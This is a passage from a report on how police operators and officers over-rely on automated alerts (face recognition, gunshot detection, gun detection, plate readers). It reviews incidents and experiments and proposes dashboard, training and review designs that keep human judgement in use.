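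These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that people trust automation too much when tasks compete for their attention. The way the aid worked may explain the difference. Students had to respond to every recommendation with the picture in front of them, so they could not forget to look, but in Skitka's flight simulation, students often missed events because the aid did not alert them. A police pilot faces both situations, and when tired or overloaded might dismiss correct alerts from one drone and overlook another that has produced none.

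The decline may start sooner in simpler work. In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), 22 soldiers watched a map for changing and hostile symbols for four hours, with a 15-minute break in the middle. In the quiet half, with four events a minute, accuracy was about 92% in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. In the busy half, with 19 events a minute, accuracy averaged about 91% and did not reliably decline in the first test session. Across both halves, responses became about a quarter slower within 45 minutes.

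Kelley and colleagues conclude that performance begins to decline after 15 minutes. The evidence is weaker than for the students' decline after 45 minutes, because the group of soldiers was small and the fall in their accuracy only just reached statistical significance. The soldiers also watched a single map and were not specifically drone operators. The students may have lasted longer because they switched between several kinds of task.

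Neither figure gives a safe length for a police shift. Four events a minute would be hectic in many control rooms, so a pilot supervising four drones on a quiet night might become bored even faster than the soldiers did. The same pilot could be overloaded ten minutes later if three calls arrived together.

### Safe flying and sound judgement

Skydio's best evidence is its record of keeping drones out of each other's way in flight, which its software does automatically and the company calls deconfliction. According to Charlton, the software had done this more than 4,500 times in live operations by February 2026, with no reported failures. If the events were independent and Skydio would have heard about any failure, the failure rate is unlikely to be above about one in 1,500. That is decent evidence that the drones can avoid one another, though a city making thousands of flights a month would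 want to rule out lower failure rates too. Most of these events presumably involved drones with separate pilots, because very few agencies then had permission for one pilot to fly several.

The record provides no evidence about how well pilots interpret what the cameras show. Even when a drone holds its position perfectly, its pilot can mistake a man's phone for a gun and report a gun to officers. Better flying software could make such mistakes more common if departments respond by giving each pilot more scenes to watch. If trust in one automated aid carries over to others, as Keller and Rice's study suggests, a pilot who has seen the software avoid every collision may also trust its fight detector too much.

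To measure judgement directly, a department could show the same pilots staged incidents while they supervise one, two and four drones, and count the events they miss, the false alerts they act on and the correct alerts they dismiss. Departments could run this test on the simulators Charlton recommends for training pilots to handle several drones. The test should include long quiet periods as well as busy ones, since a pilot who copes well with four drones for 20 minutes may do much worse in the second hour.

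## What police have done with automated alerts

Police have acted on automated alerts for years, mostly in programmes without drones. The records of those programmes are messier than experimental data, but they involve real officers who had seconds or minutes to decide whether to stop somebody. Overreliance explains some of the failures. In other cases the data were bad, a correction never reached the officers, or officers responded to an alert they doubted.

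### Face recognition trials in London

Live face recognition software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. When a face is similar enough to one on the watchlist, the software sends an alert with both pictures. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, ran ten trials of it between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, both in the control room (a van in several trials) and on the street.

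The work resembled that of a drone control room. An operator compared the two pictures and decided "on the balance of probability" whether the match was credible. If it was, the operator radioed a description to nearby officers, who tried to find the person and check their identity.

The six trials produced 42 matches that Fussey and Murray could analyse. Police judged 16 not credible and took no action. Some of these were easy to reject because the software had matched people of different sexes. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four of them in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, the software had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

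*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reported findings that the Met's system was 81% inaccurate. The Met attacked the findings. The 81% figure counts every unconfirmed match as an error, including the four people who disappeared into the crowd. The error rate among people whom officers stopped, 64%, is a better measure, and it is still too high.

Operators accepted all of the first seven matches, and six of them were wrong. They first rejected a match in the third trial, on 17 December 2018, and from then on they rejected 16 of the remaining 35. The briefings may have encouraged operators to trust the early matches. Officers heard that an alert was never enough to identify someone, but one briefing also described the system as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Officers needed to know the precision, meaning the share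 of alerts that were correct, and this could have been low even if the system had a 100% hit rate.

The later rejections are encouraging, since laboratory studies suggest that experience does little to reduce overreliance. In a 2018 evaluation of South Wales Police trials, also cited by Fussey and Murray, Davies, Innes and Dawson found that officers used the software better as they gained experience. Feedback probably helped, because officers on the street checked the person's identity soon after each accepted match.

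### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray found a "presumption to intervene": officers tended to stop the flagged person unless something prevented it. To gain time, operators sometimes radioed a description while they were still comparing the pictures. Whenever they did this, officers tried to stop the person, even if the control room later rejected the match. In the second trial at Romford, in east London, the control room made it a rule that officers would intervene when its members disagreed.

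Street officers at Romford also carried handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the control room. The devices also displayed possible matches that scored below the control room's threshold. Street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, but they often overruled the control room when it had decided against a stop. In the second Romford trial, they made the decisive choice at least five times. Two of the people they stopped were on the watchlist, including one whose match the control room had rejected, and the other three were not.

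One of those three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room decided that the match was not credible after the officers had already stopped him.

A second check can lead to more mistaken stops if either checker can start a response alone. Suppose two people each wrongly accept half of all false alerts, independently of each other. A quarter of the false alerts lead to a stop if both must agree before officers act, but three quarters do if either can act alone. The handheld devices were meant to add a safeguard, but at Romford they often let either checker act alone.

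Time pressure made this worse. At Stratford, officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person walked past them within seconds. Standing further away would have given the operator more time to decide but made the person easier to lose. South Wales officers had a similar problem at rugby matches, where a radio description of someone in a red jersey fitted much of the crowd. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed, so an operator left the van to chase a matched person on foot and stopped the wrong person. A later review found important differences between the two pictures.

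A drone could ease some of this pressure, because the operator can keep a person in view while checking the match. Fussey and Murray raise discreet monitoring as an alternative to an immediate stop. It would have spared the schoolboy that stop, but following people from the air because of a weak match is also intrusive.

### A better threshold

Much of the harm in these trials probably came from setting the alert threshold too low. The Met used the manufacturer's setting of 0.55. Fussey and Murray list the scores of the 37 usable matches from Soho and Romford, seven of which were above 0.60. Six of those seven were correct, and operators rejected the other, so nobody checked it. Officers confirmed only two of the remaining 30. A threshold just above 0.60 would have kept six of the eight correct matches and prevented all nine wrong stops in those four trials.

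The Met seems to have been relying on its operators to make up for a threshold that let through far too many false matches. This conclusion is based on only 37 matches, and a good threshold is easy to choose after seeing which matches were correct.

Jacques (2025) reports in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* that the Met now typically uses a score threshold of 0.64 and never goes below 0.6. Scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable, but the results have changed a great deal. The recent figures below come from Jacques and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

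| | Six trials, 2018–19 | September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Alerts | 42 | 2,077 |
| Known false alerts | 14, plus up to 16 that police rejected | 10 |
| People stopped after a false alert | 14 | 6 |

The Met emphasises that false alerts were only 0.0003% of the more than three million faces scanned. The share of alerts that were correct is more informative, and it was also very high, at about 99.5%, if the Met discovered every false alert. Officers made 962 arrests, none of them because of a false alert. South East Londoner, citing the deployment records, reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

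The human check does not seem to have improved nearly as much. If all 16 rejected matches in the early trials were false, police caught about half of the false alerts. In the recent period, they avoided stopping four of the ten people whom the software wrongly flagged, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Ten cases are too few for a reliable comparison, but better software and a higher threshold probably explain nearly all of the progress. At the recent rate, operators would see one false alert in about 20 deployments, so they would rarely practise catching errors and would have little reason to expect them.

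The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were Black. If 30% of the passers-by had been Black and everyone was equally likely to trigger a false alert, there would be about a 1 in 600 chance of eight or more of the ten being Black. The software may be less accurate for Black people, but a watchlist with a high proportion of Black faces could produce the same pattern, because people tend to resemble others of the same ethnicity. Independent laboratory tests found no imbalance between ethnic groups at the thresholds the Met uses. It makes little difference to the person stopped whether the imbalance comes from the software or the watchlist.

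In April 2026, the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gave a similar total of 12 false alerts in a year. Computer Weekly reported that South Wales Police say they have had no false alerts for several years and have never made a wrongful arrest with the technology. Both forces are counting their own errors, so an independent count would be useful.

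A system that gives few false alerts may still give few useful ones, because the number of wanted people who walk past matters as much as the quality of the software. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, staff remotely monitored cameras attached to lamp posts and similar structures, which is closer to how a drone control room works than using a van is. Over 470,000 people passed the cameras, and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police in London spent £320,000 scanning over 500,000 faces and got one false match and no direct arrests.

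### When officers doubt the match

Police can also respond badly to an alert that they don't believe. On 23 February 2024, the software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on bail and on the watchlist. In the High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) record that officers near London Bridge doubted the match. They questioned Thompson anyway, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. South East Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. The Met later agreed to pay him a settlement.

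The officers had noticed the evidence against the alert and gave it some weight, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. But they still expected Thompson to disprove the match. Training operators to be more sceptical would not have helped him much, since the officers already were. They needed to be willing to let him go, and to know that their force would support that decision.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

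ShotSpotter, the system that puts gunshot markers on the Las Vegas pilots' dashboard, monitors for gunfire with microphones placed around a city. Software flags a possible gunshot and estimates its location from the times and angles at which the sound reached the microphones. A reviewer at the company then listens to the recording and decides whether it was gunfire. In Chicago, a police analyst reported confirmed alerts to the city's dispatchers, who sent officers. Officers with the ShotSpotter app on their phones could also respond directly.

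Several people handled each alert, but in this procedure only the company's reviewer was responsible for identifying the sound. Police orders required an immediate dispatch.

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined all 50,176 confirmed ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021, about 97 a day, in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556, which is 10.9% of the alerts with a recorded outcome and 9.1% of all alerts. The office concluded that responses to the alerts rarely produced documented evidence of a gun crime.

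SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* disputes critics' interpretation, arguing that a lack of physical evidence doesn't make an alert false because the shooter may have picked up the shell casings and witnesses may have left or refused to talk. That is correct, so Chicago's figures can't establish what share of alerts were for real gunfire, which could be anywhere from about 11% to nearly 100%.

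SoundThinking reports a false-positive rate of 0.5% across all its customers over four years, calculated by an analytics firm. This figure is hard to accept as a measure of precision without knowing how the firm counted alerts after which officers found nothing. To identify a false alert, someone has to establish that nobody fired a gun, which an officer on an empty street usually can't do. If the firm counted such alerts as correct until proven otherwise, even a mediocre detector would have a low error rate.

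The company adds that officers would soon lose confidence in a system that kept sending them on pointless calls. They may, but an officer who finds nothing cannot tell whether a firework set off the alert or a shooting that left no trace, so officers would learn little from repeated visits about which alerts to trust.

The best argument for the system is that people often don't report gunfire. The inspector general cites research finding that residents called 911 about the noise in only 12.4% of shooting incidents in Washington, DC. SoundThinking calculates that in Chicago its alerts led police to over 800 more gunshot victims than 911 calls did. If that is right, finding those people could easily justify many wasted trips.

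The alerts may also reduce independent evidence. In a 2020 study of St. Louis that the inspector general cites, Mares and Blackburn found that 911 calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the city installed ShotSpotter, while police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%. Residents may have stopped calling because they assumed the police already knew. Dispatchers would then have fewer human reports to check an alert against.

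Sending officers to an alert that nobody can check is mainly a policy choice, and a defensible one. The effect of alerts on how officers treat people is more troubling. The inspector general linked 1,056 alerts directly to a documented stop. A keyword search found another 1,366 stops whose written reports mentioned the system, and a sample suggested that many of these referred to how often alerts occurred in the area, not to any particular alert. Some officers had apparently begun to see people differently in places with frequent alerts. Checking individual alerts would not catch this form of overreliance, in which a large number of doubtful alerts can make officers suspicious of everyone in the neighbourhood.

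Drones could improve this record or worsen it. A drone that arrives within a minute or two may show a wounded person or a car speeding away. But if Chicago's experience is typical, the operator will usually see a street with no sign of a shooting and perhaps a few people on it. Shell casings are too small to find easily from the air, so the video often won't show whether anyone fired a gun. The operator may then focus on whoever happens to be there, particularly someone who walks away quickly.

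### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that looks for guns in video from over 7,000 cameras. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff immediately review each alert and either cancel it or validate it and notify the police.

One evening in October 2025, a 16-year-old student ate a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice and put the empty packet in his pocket. Omnilert flagged the packet as a possible gun. Particle News' *Baltimore County orders retraining after AI gun alert misreads Doritos*, a summary based on district records, gives the times:

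- 7.04 p.m.: Omnilert sends the alert.
- By 7.06: safety staff cancel it.
- 7.17: the school's principal reports it.
- About 7.23: police arrive.

The student told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the packet. Body-camera footage shows officers second-guessing the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

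The reviewers correctly rejected the false alert within two minutes, but the alert then reached the police without the cancellation. The principal may not have known about the cancellation, or may have wanted to be safe. Either way, this looks more like poor communication than automation bias. An audit that counted only the reviewers' decisions would be misleading, because it would record this case as a success.

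School officials and the company said that the system had worked as intended. That is true of the software and the review, but not of the whole process, which ended with guns pointed at a teenager. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that very bad events have "multiple failure points". The district ordered retraining and clarified what principals and school police officers should do about alerts after hours, which suggests that it also thought the problem lay in the steps after the review.

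The student's family and others claimed the system was racially biased. Maryland's inspector general for education investigated and found that it was not (WMAR, *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). The district said the investigation supported its own internal review (The Baltimore Banner).

### Wrong stops after plate-reader alerts

A licence plate alert should be the easiest kind to check, because an officer can compare the plate on the screen with the one on the car. A false alert can still go unnoticed if nobody compares the plates or if the record behind the alert is wrong.

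The second problem is clearest in Sherwood, Arkansas. Police there ordered a family with an infant out of their SUV at gunpoint and handcuffed both parents. An officer discovered that the camera had read an X as a Y only after radioing the plate to a dispatcher (BroBible's *Arkansas Cops Order Family Out Of SUV At Gunpoint*). The plate was visible on the back of the SUV, but nobody had carefully compared it with the alert before the officers drew their guns. Of the cases here, this one best fits the definition of automation bias in its weak form.

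Two motoring journalists described more complicated errors in July 2026. Joel Feder was testing a Range Rover in Minnesota when police boxed him in outside a shop. He writes in *How Flock cameras wrongly tracked me for days over stolen plates* (Feder, 2026) that officers had tracked the car for days through Flock Safety's cameras. An officer showed him the photographs, and the plate was perfectly legible. It was a New Jersey manufacturer's plate with the number 10 in much smaller type than the other characters.

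Tom's Hardware's *Flock cameras mistakenly track car reviewer over 'stolen' tags* attributes the stop to a data-entry error. Feder told FOX 9 that, according to the officers, the same alert had come up for other cars with similar plates (*Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*). Perhaps the stolen-plate record left out the small number and so matched a whole series of plates, but the published accounts don't confirm this. An alert that keeps picking out different cars is good evidence that something is wrong with it, so officers who knew about the earlier alerts had a reason to check the record before surrounding anyone.

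Tim Esterdahl was driving another Jaguar Land Rover press car in Nebraska when an officer pulled him over. In *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026), he blames the camera system for matching the wrong vehicle and says the officer did exactly what he should have. The officer tried to verify the car's identification number, but the police database could not confirm it because the car belonged to the manufacturer. The failed check prolonged the stop, which lasted 90 minutes in 98°F (37°C) heat. An unconfirmed number is weak evidence that a car is stolen when the database does not handle manufacturer-owned cars.

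In Wisconsin, police stopped a woman at gunpoint twice in one week in August 2026 because a plate alert linked her car to a murder in Milwaukee. Milwaukee police said a member of staff should have deleted the alert days earlier (Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake*). Her plate matched the alert exactly, so officers who compared the two would not have found the mistake. Even a careful operator cannot catch an out-of-date alert without seeing who created it, when and why.

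The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns on such cases, keeps a list of mistaken stops. In one case in Richmond, Virginia, police had a woman's car towed after an erroneous alert placed it near a shooting. The list helps explain how errors happen but can't show how common they are, because the firm looks for failures and nobody publishes a matching count of correct alerts and of errors that officers caught in time.

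### How doubt disappears

In many of these cases, an alert became more convincing as people passed it on, although nobody had found new evidence. In the London trials, the software gave each match a score. The control room used the score to decide whether the match was credible, and officers on the street might then hear only that they should look for a woman in a black coat with a fur hood. They would not know whether the match had scored 0.55 or 0.83, or whether the people in the van had argued about it.

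A repeated alert can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. When a school principal reports a gun, a dispatcher may reasonably assume that someone has seen one. In Baltimore County, the principal's report seems to have come from the same alert that the reviewers had already cancelled. Similarly, in Feder's case, each new sighting of his car was another alert based on the same faulty match.

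An example with invented figures shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose 9 out of every 109 gun alerts are correct, the same 8% precision as the lenient detector in the earlier example. The odds that an alert is correct are then 9 to 100. Now suppose a witness also reports a gun, and such reports are ten times as likely when there is a gun as when there isn't. If the witness saw the scene independently, the odds rise to 90 to 100, or a probability of about 47%. If the witness is only repeating the alert, the probability is still 8%. Officers who can't tell whether the report is independent could therefore put the chance of a gun at about 47% when it is 8%.

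Corrections do not seem to reliably reach the people who need them in time. The cancellation in Baltimore County did not stop the police response, the Milwaukee alert stayed active after police should have deleted it, and the control room at Romford rejected the schoolboy's match too late. This may be partly because people are expected to act on an alert but do nothing after a cancellation. Someone who never receives the cancellation has no reason to notice that it is missing.

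A drone operator adds another step to this chain, but can also provide evidence that does not depend on the original alert. A clear view of a teenager holding a crisp packet would be far more useful than a second person repeating that he has a gun. But it would help him only if the operator told the officers plainly what was in his hand, and they heard it before getting out of their cars. In Baltimore County, the police still arrived about 17 minutes after the reviewers had reached the right answer.

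## Designs that keep the operator's judgement in use

The safety staff in Baltimore County had video to look at, a clear question and enough time, and they got the answer right. An operator with only a marker on a map and three other incidents open is much less likely to do so. Researchers have tried to help operators judge alerts correctly by changing the alerts, the screen, the training and the staffing. Several of these changes have helped in experiments, but nearly all take up operators' time, so a department that adopted every one could leave its staff with less attention for the video.

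### Grading alerts by likelihood

Most alert systems have a single threshold, so the operator either gets an alert or doesn't. A graded system, which psychologists call a likelihood alarm system, adds a second, higher threshold. Scores between the two produce a yellow warning, and scores above both produce a red alarm. Operators can then concentrate on the alerts most likely to be right and still see the others.

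In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested the idea with 44 master's students who ran a simulated chemical plant. The students did subtraction problems to order chemicals while a monitoring system checked 100 containers, about 30 of them faulty. After each alert they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, and they could not check whether the system was right. Each of the three versions of the system gave 68 alerts.

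| System | Colour | Share of alerts correct | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Grading mainly changed which alerts the students acted on. They could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, so these response rates imply about 22 needless repairs with one alert level, 10 with two and 9 with three. Grading did not reliably reduce the number of faulty containers they missed. This is a serious limitation for police work, where missing an event may be worse than responding to a false alert.

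A stricter threshold may achieve much the same thing. *Do We Really Need More Stages* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2020) compared graded systems with a plain alarm that sounded less often and was right 69% of the time. The 60 students missed the fewest faulty containers with the strict alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more of them. Apparently they heeded its alerts often enough to make up for the faults it missed.

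On a drone dashboard, the colours would have to reflect how often alerts of each kind had been right, not the software's raw score. If the dashboard showed the lenient detector's 27 high-scoring alerts in red, about three in four red alerts would be wrong. The students acted on every red alert because red was nearly always right and the experimenters had told them so. In an experiment by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, the share of people who responded to practically every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as precision rose from 50% to 90%. A department could reserve red for types of alert that were right at least four times in five in its own records, though few types might qualify.

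Yellow alerts also have a drawback. If operators ignored the other 82 alerts in that example, they would save 41 minutes but miss two of the nine real events the software had found.

### Showing the evidence beside the label

Operators can judge alerts better when they can check them against the underlying data. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey gave some participants this option, and it improved their decisions with both plain and graded alarms. It also made them worse at their other task with plain alarms, but not with graded alarms, probably because they could be more selective about what to check. Graded alarms with the option to check gave the best results.

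For a fight alert, the equivalent is the clip that triggered it, playing beside the live video so the operator doesn't have to search for it. For a plate alert, it is a readable photograph of the plate next to the plate number and vehicle description in the police record, along with who created the record, when and why. The photograph would have helped in Sherwood, where an officer discovered the misread letter too late. In Milwaukee, the plates matched but the alert was out of date, so only the information about the record could have helped.

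Rejecting an alert should also take no more clicks than accepting it, since people correct fewer errors when correction takes extra effort.

But people do not always use the evidence they have. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had engineering students manage a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The students could click to see all the readings they needed to check a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong one, 74% of them followed it. Most of these students had skipped some of the relevant readings, but about a fifth had opened them all. Better access to evidence can help people who would otherwise not look, but it does much less for those who look and then defer to the software, which is the strong form of automation bias.

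The wording of the label may also matter, since labels swayed Howard's volunteers. An operator who sees "object in hand" would still have to judge what the object is, which the label "gun" seems to settle. This is a guess based on face matching, though it would be easy to test.

### Judging before seeing the software's answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick, habitual decision so that the person has to think about it. Doctors do this with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", short pauses before they settle on a diagnosis. On a dashboard, the simplest version would be to ask operators what they see before showing them what the software detected.

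*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions. In one forcing design, participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately.

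| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but it did not improve overall accuracy, and people using it still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing seems to have reduced overreliance partly by making people reject more of the AI's advice, including good advice.

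The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so there is no good reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a quick first answer. People found the forcing designs more complex and tended to give lower ratings to the designs they caught more errors with. Results were weaker on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. There, forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, but the gain for everyone else was too small to distinguish from chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tests such designs in AI-assisted writing, notes that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

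Judging first is not a complete protection, since Hua's participants always did so and still abandoned many correct answers.

A police department should probably not slow down the launch, because it can call the drone back. Telling officers that a man has a gun is hard to undo, so forcing is better placed between seeing the video and using the radio. The dashboard could ask the operator to choose "weapon", "other object" or "can't tell" before it displays the software's label. At ten seconds each, this would take 18 minutes for all 109 alerts in the lenient example, but only about three minutes for the 19 or so that seemed worth reporting.

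Operators usually know why the drone took off, which makes it difficult for them to judge the video independently. To address this, the first marker could show only "check this camera", or a colleague who has not seen the alert could describe the video.

### Explanations

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce overreliance. An operator who knows why the software reported a fight should be able to spot bad reasoning, but Bansal's participants, for example, accepted more wrong advice when the AI explained it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. Their experiment can't establish this, because every participant who saw the AI's suggestions also got explanations.

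Explanations can help when they make an answer quick to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced overreliance on an AI that solved mazes, but only when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made errors easy to see. These conditions probably account for much of the disagreement between studies about whether explanations help. People weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and a long explanation of a hard question doesn't make checking easier.

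For a number plate alert, "six of seven characters match" is a useful explanation because the operator then knows to check the seventh. "Rapid arm movement, 94% confidence" is much less useful because watching the clip takes about as long as thinking about the explanation. A box around a man's hand is quick to check, but it may draw attention away from the rest of the image. Departments should test explanations on wrong alerts as well as correct ones, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong alert is worse than no explanation.

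### Training that includes failures

Letting people experience a software failure can change how they behave, whereas telling them that software can fail does little good. In a 2008 study of 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that participants checked a diagnostic aid's advice more thoroughly if it had occasionally failed during their training.

The life-support experiment by Bahner and colleagues shows how specific this effect is. The experimenters warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. In the 100-minute test, these students checked the system about 19 times a minute when there was no alarm, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of them missed it too, compared with 80% of those who had only been warned.

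When the aid missed a fault for the second time, 22% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked it too, so they had learned almost as much from one failure on the job as others had from the training. That is encouraging, but in a control room the first failure may involve a real victim, and the operator may never hear about it.

The training had no effect on commission errors, as students who had experienced missed faults were just as likely to follow the wrong diagnosis later. In earlier work by the same group, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely when there was no alarm. People seem to have distrusted only the function that had failed. This differs from Keller and Rice's finding that people did not judge two aids separately, perhaps because the students had experienced the failures one at a time and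 got feedback on them.

Operators therefore need to practise with both false alerts and missed events. A department could replay its own video in a simulator, including a crisp packet that the software labelled as a gun and a fight that it missed. The students' training with the aid included three 20-minute exercises, so this should not take much time. It is much less clear how long the benefit lasts, because the test came straight after the training. The test also involved very few people, and the 80% and 18% figures represent about eight and two students.

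### Planted test events

Airports keep giving screeners this kind of experience at work by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener presses the button to report it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. This technique, called threat image projection, makes targets less rare, gives screeners feedback and measures how many they catch.

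Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to plant an image in about 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

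Scoring an operator fairly takes many test events. When the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 events per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is enough to compare groups. For decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 events. If an operator handled 100 alerts a shift and 3% were tests, reaching 100 test events would take about 33 shifts, or roughly two months at four shifts a week.

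The study shows that planted images measure performance well, but it does not show that they improve it. The evidence from video is less promising. In *Threat image projection in CCTV*, Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) described the UK Home Office's case for inserting test images into live CCTV during normal shifts. *CCTV: A challenging case for threat image projection implementation* later reported an experiment in which 73 people watched a 90-minute video of an industrial plant, and some of them saw inserted objects. There were signs that the objects made people more alert, but the benefit was not statistically significant. It is also harder to insert a convincing fight into CCTV than a knife into an X-ray, because the knife can be a still picture but the fight has to move realistically through a real street.

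Control rooms could test operators by inserting recorded alerts into the queue, which would be easier than altering live video. Some recordings should show real events and others should be false alerts, so that operators can't score well by rejecting everything. The dashboard would have to label each alert as a test as soon as the operator responded, and prevent it from being sent to officers.

### Measuring whether operators check

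Bahner and colleagues measured checking as the share of relevant readings a student opened before acting on a diagnosis. Students who caught a later, wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of these readings for the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. On a dashboard, the relevant checks might be playing the clip, enlarging the plate and reading the date of the police record. An operator who approves a ten-second clip after two seconds can't have watched all of it.

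*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests several other warning signs. Reviewers may take less time while approving at the same rate, disagree with the software less as a shift goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these proves overreliance, because improved software would also deserve quicker approval. Someone who knows what really happened can review a sample of past decisions to help distinguish overreliance from justified trust.

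A department can measure the influence of alerts more directly with test clips. Let H be the share of real events that an operator accepts as real, and F the share of harmless clips that they wrongly accept. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, separates two quantities:

ability to tell them apart: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold for saying yes: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose an operator accepts 70% of real fights and 10% of harmless clips as fights when there is no label, and 85% and 25% when the screen shows the label "fight". Their d′ is about the same, at 1.8 without the label and 1.7 with it, but c falls from 0.38 to −0.18. The label has made them readier to accept a clip as a fight without helping them tell real fights from harmless clips.

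Some shift in a person's threshold is reasonable if the label is usually right. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) therefore proposes comparing the person's threshold with the best one for the system they are using, both when it sounds an alarm and when it is silent. A simple alternative is to attach the labels at random, as Howard's team in effect did, so that they carry no information and any shift is overreliance.

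Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements are also a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use them for purposes other than improving oversight. The measurements can stop working once staff know they are being scored on them. An operator whose manager tracked review times could leave each clip open for ten seconds while looking at something else.

### A second reviewer

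Having a second person review alerts seems the most natural safeguard, and Axon plans a form of this for Vision. How much it helps depends on how independently that person judges. The lenient detector from the earlier example produces 9 true alerts and 100 false ones. A careful reviewer passes 95% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones, while a reviewer who defers to the software passes the same share of true alerts but 50% of the false ones.

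| Reviewers | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| One who defers to the software | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |
| One careful reviewer | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Two careful reviewers, the second copying the first | 8.6 | 10 | 46% |
| Two careful reviewers judging independently | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |

One careful reviewer passes 8.55 true alerts and 10 false ones, so precision is 8.55 / (8.55 + 10), or 46%. If an equally careful and independent colleague then passes 95% of those true alerts and 10% of the false ones, precision rises to 8.12 / (8.12 + 1), or 89%. The colleague checks only 19 alerts, which takes about nine minutes, but also rejects one more real event every two or three shifts.

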